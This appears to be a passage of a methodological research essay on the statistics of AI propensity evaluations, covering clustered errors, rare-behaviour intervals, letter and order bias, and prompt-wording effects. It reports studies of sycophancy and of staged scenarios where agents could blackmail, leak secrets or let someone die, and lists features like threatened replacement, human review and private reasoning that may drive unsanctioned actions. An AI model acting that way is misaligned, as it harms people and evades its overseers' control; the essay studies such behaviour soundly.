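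SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j≠i (s_i,c − s̄)(s_j,c − s̄) ).

Suppose an evaluation has 20 question stems with ten paraphrases each, and a model gives the target answer to every version of ten stems and to no version of the other ten. The ordinary standard error, which treats all 200 responses as independent, is 3.5 percentage points. Clustering by stem raises it to 11.2 points, the same as for 20 independent items.

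Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors on real results from Anthropic models. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The ratio of 3.05 means that the DROP questions provided only as much information as about one-ninth that number of independent questions.

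To plan an evaluation, it helps to know the correlation ρ between items that share a stem, because with m items per stem, clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured ρ on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. For the small model tested, ρ was about 0.74. Scores on 100 problems typically varied from sample to sample by 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the right value only 51% of the time.

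The correlation can also be low. It was about 0.03 among tasks from the same project in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks from 12 software projects. The table covers a range of correlations for 1,000 items that paraphrase 50 stems, with 20 items per stem.

| Correlation within a stem | Equivalent number of independent items | 95% margin near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
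| 0.03 | about 640 | ±3.9 points |
| 0.3 | about 150 | ±8.0 points |
| 0.74 | about 66 | ±12.0 points |

With a correlation of 0.74, even an unlimited number of paraphrases would make the 50 stems worth no more than 68 independent items.

This matters for the 2022 sycophancy questions, whose political items reuse a limited number of topics. The three-point margin for 1,000 of these items holds only if answers on the same topic are almost uncorrelated. The answers could be almost uncorrelated, because a model that always gives the same opinion on a topic will agree with some users and disagree with others. But if a model defers to users on some topics and not others, the margin is wider than three points.

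With very few stems, even clustered methods understate the error. Qiu tried another way to allow for clustering, resampling whole templates. The resulting 95% intervals contained the right value 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. When all the SWE-bench tasks came from a single project, the intervals never contained the right value, because one project gives no information about how projects differ. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) also found that clustered intervals were too narrow in small simulated evaluations.

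Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results or a pilot study, then multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the mathematics problems, the widened intervals contained the right value 93–98% of the time. With ten templates, that fell to 76% when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, which evaluators may also want to measure for a rare harmful action.

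### Rare behaviours

Suppose a model never shows a behaviour in 100 independent runs. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, as though the behaviour were impossible. But if the true rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of seeing no cases, so the result is compatible with a rate of about 3%. More generally, after n runs without a case, the upper 95% limit is about 3/n.

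Rare behaviours can also produce a false trend. If two models both have a true rate of 1%, each has a 37% chance of showing no cases in 100 runs and a 26% chance of showing two or more. A chart could put the smaller model at 0% and the larger one at 2%, which would look as if the behaviour had emerged with size. Distinguishing true rates of 1% and 2% takes about 2,300 runs per model.

The Wilson interval handles such cases better. With p̂ as the observed score and z = 1.96, its limits are

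[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

| Result | Ordinary 95% interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 30 | 32% to 68% | 33% to 67% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 of 100 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 1.1% to 2.9% | 1.3% to 3.1% |

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 items and true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With 100 items, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer items. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones performed well at every size.

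The bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the observed results, did not solve the problem. If the data contain no cases, neither does any resample, so the estimated error is zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) likewise found bootstrap intervals too narrow in most simulations and advises against them for fewer than 100 items.

Others consider the ordinary formula good enough for most evaluations. Miller recommends it whenever there are many questions, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* puts the threshold at about 100. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the formula usually works when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough. Their caution is justified for propensities, because the error also depends on how many times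 the behavior occurs. If the true rate is 0.1%, 1,000 runs will produce only about one occurrence.

For example, Blandfort and Pawar placed models in 24 staged situations where an agent could resort to blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die, and ran each situation 20 times. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action. With 20 runs, the upper limit on the rate of harmful action in a single situation is still about 14%. For the average across the 24 situations, which draws on 480 runs, it is about 0.6%. That lower limit does not apply to new situations. Even if the 24 were a random sample of all such situations, the models could still misbehave every time in up to about 12% of the others.

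### Split-half reliability

Evaluators often want to know whether a pattern of scores is more than noise. Blandfort and Pawar faced this problem when they asked models to predict how often they would show a behaviour under different conditions. The models' direct predictions had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their measured behaviour. The models might be poor at predicting their own behaviour, or the measured rates might be too noisy to predict.

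Split-half reliability helps distinguish these explanations. In its basic form, researchers randomly split the runs from each condition into two halves, calculate a rate for each half, and correlate the two sets of rates across conditions. The halves will agree if the conditions truly differ and there are enough runs, but the correlation will be close to zero if the differences are only noise.

Reliability is the share of the observed variance that reflects true differences. Suppose the true rates are near 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Reliability is then 0.44 with 20 runs per condition and 0.80 with 100. The square root of reliability is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation expected even from a perfect predictor. With 20 runs the ceiling is 0.67, so a predictor with an observed correlation of 0.5 would have an estimated correlation of 0.75 with the true rates.

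Blandfort and Pawar estimated reliability by simulating 300 pairs of repeated measurements from the observed rates and numbers of runs. They dropped the six combinations of model and evaluation with a reliability under 0.5, where noise outweighs the true differences. Five of the six came from a test of demographic bias. They dropped another nine because the model never showed the behaviour in any condition, which left no differences to predict. These 15 combinations therefore do not explain the weak self-predictions.

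The cutoff may be too lenient, however, because the simulation used observed rates, which already contained sampling error. If every condition had the same true rate, the simulated pairs would still have a correlation of about 0.5, because the simulation would treat the original noise as real differences between conditions.

The same reasoning applies to differences between models. The five invented scores have a variance of 62 squared percentage points. With 200 independent items, sampling error accounts for about 12 of these, so the reliability is about 0.8. If the items were ten paraphrases of each of 20 stems, with a correlation of 0.5 within stems, sampling error alone could produce a variance of about 65, which is more than the 62 observed. That figure assumes the models' errors are uncorrelated, but all five models answered the same items, so part of the error would cancel when comparing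 them. Estimating how much would require the item-level results.

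## Can the order and lettering of the answers create a size trend?

Some models mostly answer "A", largely regardless of the options' content, and this bias tends to be strongest in small models. If it weakens with size, scores can rise or fall even though the models' preferences stay the same.

### Letter bias and order bias

Letter bias is a preference for an answer label, such as A, regardless of the option's content. Order bias is a preference for an option because of its position in the list. The first option is usually labeled A, so swapping two options changes both their letters and their positions, and either bias could explain a changed answer.

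In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested letter bias and order bias separately. To test letter bias, they kept the options in place and reversed the letters, so a list of two was lettered B, A. To test order bias, they reversed the list but kept each option's letter. Each test gives a flip rate, the share of items on which the chosen content changes. The table shows the flip rates of three Llama 2 chat models on Winogrande, which asks which of two words fits a gap in a sentence.

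| Parameters | Letters reversed | List reversed | Ordinary swap (both change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4% | 97% | 100% |
| 13 billion | 89% | 4% | nearly 100% |
| 70 billion | 96% | 20% | 100% |

The smallest model chose answers by their position, and the two larger ones chose by letter. In the ordinary swap, all three changed their answer on nearly every question, so the content of the answers had little effect.

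The favoured letter can also change between sizes within a model family. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model chose A 57% of the time, the 13-billion model 1% and the 70-billion model 7%. A was the correct answer to 23% of the questions. If A was usually the target answer in a propensity evaluation, biases like these could make the measured propensity fall steeply from the 7-billion to the 13-billion model even if the underlying propensity was the same.

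Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues randomised the answers' letters and positions independently for several families of base models. Letter bias was more common than order bias, and both tended to decline with model size, though order bias declined more. They suspected that small models favour "A" because it often begins an English sentence. When they replaced the label B with I, which begins sentences even more often, the small models switched to favouring I. Using labels with similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, made letter bias somewhat less common, but order bias grew.

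### A size trend that disappeared

The main experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shows how these biases can create a size trend. They measured the entropy of the census answers from their 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, scaled here from 0, when one option gets all the probability, to 1, when every option gets an equal share. With two options, a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47 and a 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97.

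With the options in the census form's order, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the entropy of base models' answers by about the same amount. The rise looked much the same for every question. Among real respondents, entropy differed between questions, because answers about sex split almost evenly while most people answered "no" when asked about giving birth in the past year.

The researchers then asked each question with the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many, and averaged the probability of each answer across orders, regardless of its letter. The trend disappeared, and base models' entropy was close to 1 at every size and for every question.

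To find the cause, they randomly varied which answer was labeled "A" and measured how far the probability of "A" exceeded an equal share. All the models had a substantial letter bias, but it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter every time. This bias concentrated the small models' probability on one option and lowered their entropy, so entropy rose with model size as the bias weakened.

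The bias was about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models. Content did have more influence on the instruction-tuned models, as the entropy of their answers after randomisation varied more from question to question. These answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. Even GPT-4, the closest to the human data, was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

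A model has no household or income, so an even split is a reasonable response to a census form. But the researchers found very similar patterns when they gave opinion surveys to the models with public weights.

Letter and order effects do not always shrink as models get larger. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) reversed the order of the options in 271 opinion questions and sampled 50 answers to each version from nine models. They also tested four other changes known to affect human respondents. Across all five changes, the size of the effect had no consistent relation to model size in the Llama 2 family. Evaluators therefore need to measure the bias in the models they are comparing.

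### How a constant preference can produce a trend

Suppose every item has two options and the target answer is A in half of the items. A model follows the letter alone in a share g of its answers. In the rest it follows the content and chooses the target answer with probability q. The answers that follow the letter match the target half the time, so

score = (1 − g)q + 0.5g.

Letter bias pulls the score towards 50%. With a constant q of 70%, a model that always follows the letter (g = 1) scores 50%, and one that follows it in a fifth of its answers (g = 0.2) scores 66%. These are the scores of the smallest and largest models in the invented example, so the 16-point rise could come entirely from letter bias weakening as models get larger. If q were 30%, the same change in g would lower the score from 50% to 34%, so any constant preference would look stronger in the larger models.

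The formula also reproduces the three middle scores, with g at 60%, 85% and 10%. This is not evidence that letter bias caused them, because g can be chosen for each model to fit any score between 50% and 70%. Evaluators have to measure g by asking each item in both orders. If answers based on content stay the same in both orders, g equals the flip rate, and q can be estimated as the share of target answers among the items that did not flip.

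This estimate assumes that the model's preferences on the items that flipped would have been similar to its preferences on the other items. If items flip mainly where the model has little preference, the estimate exaggerates its overall leaning. At g = 1, no items are left for estimating q.

An unbalanced answer key adds a second effect. Let a be the share of letter-driven answers that go to A, and b the share of items in which A is the target answer. Then

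score = (1 − g)q + g[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)].

When b is one half, the bracket equals one half for any value of a, which gives the first formula again. In the table, q stays at 70% and all letter-driven answers are assumed to go to A.

| Items with A as the target | Small model (g = 1) | Large model (g = 0.2) | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 66% | +16 points |
| 90% | 90% | 74% | −16 points |
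| 10% | 10% | 58% | +48 points |

Real evaluations can be this unbalanced. *GYROval*, the benchmark of cultural values, labels its options 1 and 2 and always presents them in the same order. A check of the wording could identify which answer counts towards the score in 141 of the items, and it was option 2 in 129 of them. On those items, a model that always chose option 2 would score 91%, and one that always chose option 1 would score 9%. Option 2 is also slightly longer on average.

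The team used a fixed order because a pilot study had found no substantial order effects, but they have no record of the pilot's size or which models it tested. They acknowledge that a preference for one option would shift a model's score by a constant amount. The benchmark's rankings stayed fairly stable across topics, roles and languages, but this does not rule out such a shift, because the same preference could affect all of those conditions.

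### Two parts of one bias score

A common way to measure option bias is to count how often a model picks each letter across a whole benchmark and calculate the standard deviation of the shares. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows that this pooled score combines two factors.

They ask each item once per rotation of its options, so that every option appears in every place. With four options, a model that sticks to one content picks A, B, C and D once each. Such an item adds nothing to the unevenness, which can come only from items where the chosen content changes. It follows that

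pooled score = flip rate × positional skew.

The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares, computed only over the items on which a model flips. Suppose one model flips on 60% of four-option items and its answers to them divide 40/20/20/20 among the letters, which gives a skew of 0.087. Another flips on only 12% but always answers A on those, which gives a skew of 0.433. Both have a pooled score of 0.052, although order affects the first model's choices on five times as many items.

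Ok and colleagues calculated both factors for 41 open-weight checkpoints from seven families on 12 benchmarks. The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95, whereas skew had a correlation of only −0.33 with accuracy. Part of the first correlation is arithmetic, because an item that flips must receive at least one wrong answer. A model with 90% accuracy on four-option items can therefore flip on at most 40% of them. But the correlation was still −0.88 among four-option results with accuracy too low for this limit to matter.

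Flips were concentrated on items where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. When an item that flipped was compared with one that didn't, the one that flipped had the smaller gap between these probabilities about 85% of the time. This finding matters more for propensities, where there is usually no accuracy to measure. It suggests that a model with weak preferences will flip often, whatever its size. Where larger models have clearer preferences, they should flip less often and dilution should weaken.

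Comparing models by the pooled score alone can be misleading. When Ok and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions, the pooled score and the flip rate moved in opposite directions in about one in six of the cases where both changes were clear. Post-trained models usually flipped less, but their remaining flips were sometimes more skewed toward particular letters.

Answer order hardly affects some recent models, at least on knowledge questions. Ok and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the same MMLU questions, once in each of four answer orders and a second time in the first order.

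| Model | Answer changed on repeating the same order | Answer changed on a different order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often when the order changed than when the same question was repeated in the same order. Without the repeats, evaluators would have mistaken ordinary randomness for order bias. The formulas above need the same correction when a model's answers vary from one call to the next.

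### Tests and remedies

Many tests of option bias depend on a known right answer. For example, evaluators can move every correct answer to A and see how far accuracy changes. Most propensity items have no right answer, and a model may give the target answer often because it has the propensity. *GYROval* lists three checks that work without an answer key, all of which use both orders:

- whether the model chooses each place about half the time overall
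- how often its choice conflicts between the two orders
- how consistently it favours one place

The flip rate and positional skew do not need an answer key either.

The simplest remedy is to ask every item in every order and average the results. An item with two options needs two versions, and an item with four needs 24. Using only rotations reduces the 24 to four but misses some flips. In the four-option results that Ok and colleagues checked, 38% of items flipped across the rotations and 47% across all 24 orders. When the budget is fixed, swapping the order may be a better use of calls than repeating the same prompt. *GYROval*'s review of earlier work cites a comparison at equal cost in which swapping orders gave GPT-4 62.5% agreement and repeating the prompt gave 60.9%.

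Averaging choices over both orders makes the target option A as often as option B, but the measured preference is still diluted. A model that always answers A scores 50%, whatever it would prefer if it followed the content. Evaluators who can read the probabilities can do better by averaging log-odds. Suppose the target answer gets 60% when it is option A and 30% when it is option B. Its log-odds are 0.41 and −0.85, which average −0.22, so the model slightly prefers the alternative. Half the difference, 0.63, is the effect of the letter and position. This separation is exact if that effect adds the same amount to option A's log-odds in both orders.

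Wei, Wu and colleagues proposed a version of this remedy for any number of options. They ask each item in one order and in the reverse, multiply each answer's two probabilities, and choose the answer with the largest product. Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C. This cancels a preference that rises or falls steadily from A to D, but not a preference for A and D over B and C.

In prior correction, evaluators estimate how much a model favours each letter regardless of content, then divide each letter's probability by that estimate. If a model gives A 60% and B 40% on an item but favours A by 70 to 30 regardless of content, the corrected probabilities are about 39% and 61%, and the choice changes to B. PriDe, one such method, estimates the letter preference from a small sample of items.

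Ok and colleagues compared the methods on tests with at least four options. Prior correction reduced the skew but barely changed the flip rate. Reversed pairs removed about a third of the flips and part of the skew. In the table, the accuracy range is the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy when all correct answers have the same letter. Reversals are pairs of models whose ranking depends on the order of the answers.

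| Remedy | Accuracy range | Ranking reversals | Change in accuracy | Change in consistently wrong items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| Prior correction (PriDe) | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversed pairs | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| Correction, then reversed pairs | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

Ranking reversals matter most when comparing models by size, and prior correction alone did not reduce them. Using reversed pairs reduced them but also made many answers consistently wrong. A propensity evaluation has no answer key to show which stable answers reflect a real preference, so nobody could detect the equivalent error there. With two options, the combined answer is also the same whichever order comes first, so the flip rate is zero by construction and is not evidence that reversed pairs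 worked.

Prior correction and reversed pairs both need token probabilities, which commercial services rarely provide. For models that return only text, *GYROval* describes swapping the options as the only workable remedy. According to its review, telling a model that the order is random does not remove the bias, and neither does asking it to reason step by step. Removing the letters and comparing the probabilities of the option texts reduces the bias, but in one study it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on one test and 7.0 on another.

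Free-text answers avoid letters, but they need a judge and can include refusals and unreadable replies. They may also measure something different from forced-choice answers. In a spot check of an earlier values benchmark, five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither side. A forced choice would have recorded a preference on each of those five items.

### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

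The best-known size trend based on forced choices comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred, A or B. They then fitted a utility model, which assigns each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). It predicts the probability of choosing x over y as

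P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability. Larger models expressed more confident preferences, and one utility model described their choices better. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, cycles made up less than 1% of the sampled triples.

Mazeika and colleagues controlled for order by asking most prompts ten times, using both orders, and averaging the answers. A model that always picked A therefore counted as indifferent between the two options, and they argue that it is. For example, GPT-4o answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging the two orders also made the utility model fit better across many models. Ok and colleagues found that flips occur on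 close choices, which supports interpreting the habit as indifference in models that can use lettered options well.

Averaging the two orders is a less convincing safeguard for very small models. A model that cannot connect the letters with the outcomes will also give the same letter in both orders, and averaging turns its answers into the same 50/50 split. The model then looks indifferent between every pair of outcomes, and a randomly sampled triple forms a cycle 25% of the time, even if the model would show preferences in another format. Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rare in larger models. Part of the rise in coherence could therefore come from a decline in letter bias, and averaging the orders would not remove this effect. They also obtained stable preferences with other labels, such as Red and Blue, but showed this only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, not for the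 smallest models in the trend.

Forcing a model to choose may also create an apparent preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) retested the finding that GPT-4o values lives differently by country. It compared all pairs of 11 countries in both directions. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. The ranking could be an artefact of the forced choice, but GPT-4o may also have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer. The ranking could still matter when a model has to choose.

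Khan and colleagues also reversed the response scales of 180 opinion questions for five models. The reversal often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

Later studies have found coherent choices in small models too. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven recent models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The figure for Qwen3.5-9B, which has only 9 billion parameters, was 93.6%. A model with coherent choices can still be influenced by which other options are offered. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a clearly inferior option routinely changed the odds of choosing one of the two original options over the other. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study that found only moderate coherence in models' actual choices,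 as opposed to their stated ones.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a harder test using seven versions of each of 100 original outcomes, ranked from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, ten times in each order. A coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 met this standard across all seven versions.

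| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with size. Turning on reasoning improved the smallest model's coherence more than switching to either larger model without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a far less capable model, reached 60.0% without reasoning.

Letter bias would distort this test in the opposite direction. A model that always answered A would choose every version exactly half the time. The test requires only that the rate never falls, so this flat rate would count as perfectly coherent. Ajayi and colleagues also checked whether choices followed the improvements. They found a significant trend in 81.5% of the comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B, so a flat rate cannot explain most of its result. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, which had the highest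 coherence score at 80.1%, they found a significant trend in only 58.0%.

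## How far does the wording of the prompt move the result?

In the dispute over Anthropic's sycophancy questions, adding a few words to the prompt raised one OpenAI base model's score and lowered another's. Besides the order of the options, evaluators choose the instructions, punctuation, labels and tone, and any of these can change a score without changing the question's meaning.

### One wording is a sample of one

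An evaluator could put the same question in thousands of reasonable ways, and usually picks one. For model m and wording w, the score has four parts:

score = T_m + W_w + D_m,w + sampling error.

T_m is the model's average score over all reasonable wordings. W_w is the shift this wording causes in every model's score, and D_m,w is the additional shift specific to this model. Adding items reduces the sampling error but doesn't change W_w or D_m,w, because every item uses the same wording.

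When two models are given the same wording, W_w cancels out of the gap between them, but D_m,w does not. Suppose D has a standard deviation of 5 points, and both models answer the same 200 items and score near 50%. The choice of items alone gives the gap a standard error of 3.5 points, by the earlier rule of thumb for shared items. Including the wording raises it to 7.9. With 10,000 items, the standard error from items alone falls to 0.5, but the total falls only to 7.1. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives the same result for judges. If a judge happens to favour one system, only adding more judges can reduce the error.

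The table shows what this means for a size trend. It takes the five invented models and adds two more invented wordings.

| Parameters | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50% | 56% | 58% |
| 4 billion | 58% | 64% | 62% |
| 16 billion | 53% | 59% | 53% |
| 64 billion | 68% | 74% | 64% |
| 256 billion | 66% | 72% | 58% |
| Slope per fourfold increase | +4.2 points | +4.2 points | +0.2 points |

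The second wording raises every score by six points and does not change the slope. The third raises the smallest model's score by eight points and lowers the largest model's by eight, so the trend almost disappears.

The shifts can change the slope even if they are unrelated to size. If they were random and independent, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the slope would vary from wording to wording with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. A slope of 4.2 is large by comparison. If the shifts had a standard deviation of 10 points, the slope's would be 3.2, and wording alone could easily produce a slope of 4.2.

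Whether a wording shifts all models equally can also depend on the scale used to measure the shift. A wording that adds 1 to every model's log-odds raises a model at 50% to 73%, but a model at 5% to only about 13%.

### Early evidence from capability tests

On capability tests, the effect of wording can differ greatly between models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tried ten prompt formats on each of 53 tasks, changing only details such as capital letters, spacing, or the punctuation between a label and its text. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points of accuracy, and for LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points on one task.

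They also compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B. When one model led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items. Two evaluators using different formats could therefore have reported significant effects of model size in opposite directions, and testing more items would have made both more confident.

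*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large (780 million parameters) by 28%, but raised that of Flan-T5-XL, the next size up, by 46%.

For 15 of 25 tasks, two paraphrases of the instruction produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. Chance probably exaggerated these reversals, because they came from the most extreme pairs among roughly 200 paraphrases per task, and each paraphrase was tested on only 100 items. But chance does not explain the whole effect of wording, because differences between instructions were statistically significant for 21 of the 25 tasks.

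### How much comes from rigid scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring. A program that looks for an exact string, or compares the probabilities of the option labels, can mark a correct answer wrong because the model expressed it differently. A new wording can therefore change the score by changing only how the model expresses its answers.

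One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates when the study scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a judge checked the model's written answer against the correct one. Switching to the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates, for the four open models, from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the conventional scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, the rankings were about equally stable with the program and the judge.

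In an extreme case, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small models to reason before answering ARC questions but scored only the first character of each reply. Accuracy appeared to fall by 72–88%, because a reply might begin with a word like "Let's" instead of the answer letter. When they made each model finish the same reasoning with a single letter, accuracy recovered fully on average.

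The objection applies to many propensity evaluations because items with lettered options are often scored with the probability comparison that made Gemma 2 look so unstable. Changing the template could shift those probabilities without changing what the model would write if it answered freely, and this effect could vary with model size.

One reason to expect that better scoring will not remove the problem from propensity evaluations is that the judge has to decide whether a reply amounts to flattery or deception, which leaves more room for error than comparing a factual answer with the correct one. In Messing's safety data, the combination of judge and judging instructions accounted for 12.4% of the variance of the average score, although the instructions' overall effect was negligible. That small overall effect does not show that rewording the questions put to the tested models would matter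 little.

Second, Hua and colleagues' results are less reassuring for individual answers than for averages. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark. On ARC, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 for 86% of questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 52%. Even with a judge, the rank correlation for the four open models on GPQA was only 0.50. Average accuracy can stay steady when a change in wording makes some answers right and others wrong, but a propensity score will move if the change pushes most answers the same way, as a more deferential tone might.

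Third, a model may know the answer to a factual question well enough to give it under any phrasing, but many propensity items have no such answer. Wording may have the most influence where a model has only a weak preference, as Ok and colleagues found for option order.

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested ten post-trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were not reliably less sensitive to wording. If they had been, evaluators could have concentrated on checking small models. The correlation between model size and the gap from best to worst prompt ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across five benchmarks. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, the gap was 8 points for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 50 for one with 7.2 billion. Scoring answers by their first character may have widened some of these gaps, and the range of model sizes is narrow.

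### Rewording propensity tests

In July 2026, a small team on an AI safety training programme tested the hypotheses that more capable models are less sensitive to rewording on alignment tests and that deeper changes to a prompt have larger effects. They had a language model write 26 variations of each prompt, ranging from typos and formatting to changes of tone and framing. They gave these to 14 models in tests of honesty, sycophancy and attempts at persuasion. The results were inconsistent across tests and models, and did not clearly support either hypothesis.

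One variation, presenting the situation as hypothetical, consistently made the models more sycophantic, and the increase was smaller in more capable models. This correlation was statistically significant, but it was largely due to a few of the weaker models, from the Llama family. The team warned that they had picked this combination out of many. Twenty-six variations and three tests give 78 possible correlations with capability, and about four would be significant by chance alone. A hypothetical framing also arguably changes the meaning of a request, because the user no longer needs advice about a real situation.

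The project took five days and about $80 of computing, so the samples were small. The honesty and persuasion tests had two base prompts each, and the sycophancy test had three. The team repeated each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times. For a test with two base prompts, that gives eight answers per variation from each model. If the true rate is near 50%, eight answers have a margin of error of about 35 points, so the team could have missed even a large relation between capability and sensitivity.

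More repeats would not have made up for having too few base prompts. Many scores were also close to 0% or 100%, so rewording could move them very little in one direction. Still, rewording usually changed sycophancy scores by more than repeating the same prompt did. This is some evidence that wording can matter for recent models, but it does not show how the effect varies with model size.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compares the effect of wording with the effect of the pressure a sycophancy test is meant to study. The researchers put several kinds of pressure on models that handle images and text, and wrote three extra paraphrases of each kind. On the log-odds scale, the spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between paraphrases of the same kind. The two most effective kinds stood out in every wording, but the order of the weaker ones was less clear across paraphrases.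 This much variation might hide a modest difference between models, even though a strong effect can still be detected.

Paraphrases like these differ from the social cues in *SyPS*, which keeps the user's situation the same but adds signs of confidence, distress or a wish for reassurance. Requests for reassurance and emotional pressure often made models more sycophantic, and instructions to judge independently tended to make them less so. A model that responds to these cues is showing the tendency being tested. Averaging over the cues as if they were paraphrases would hide part of the result, so evaluators have to decide in advance which changes to the prompt should not affect the model's behavior.

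*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of instructions with the same meaning on questionnaires about personality and moral attitudes. Nine models answered seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times each. Scores changed relatively little between the two sets for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini but more for some other models, and an uneven shift like this can alter comparisons between models.

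The instructions also affected which questions the models answered. Under the first set of instructions, 13% of the questions had no usable answer after up to five attempts. A score that averages only the usable answers can therefore change when a model skips different questions, even if its opinions stay the same.

However, Shao and colleagues used the first instructions in April 2026 and the second in June. The companies could have updated their models in between, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with wording. Good agreement between repeats does not rule this out, because all five repeats used the same instructions in the same period.

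### A randomised study of 23 models

The UK AI Security Institute's study is much larger. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of their staged situations independently, so that each feature's effect is an average over many versions of the rest of the prompt. They called six features strategic, because a model that was pursuing a goal of its own would have reason to respond to them:

- whether the model has a stated goal
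- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether someone threatens to replace or restrict the model
- whether humans will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
- whether its reasoning is private

The other six were instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, instructions on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning.

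They estimated the effects with a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − … − c₁₂)).

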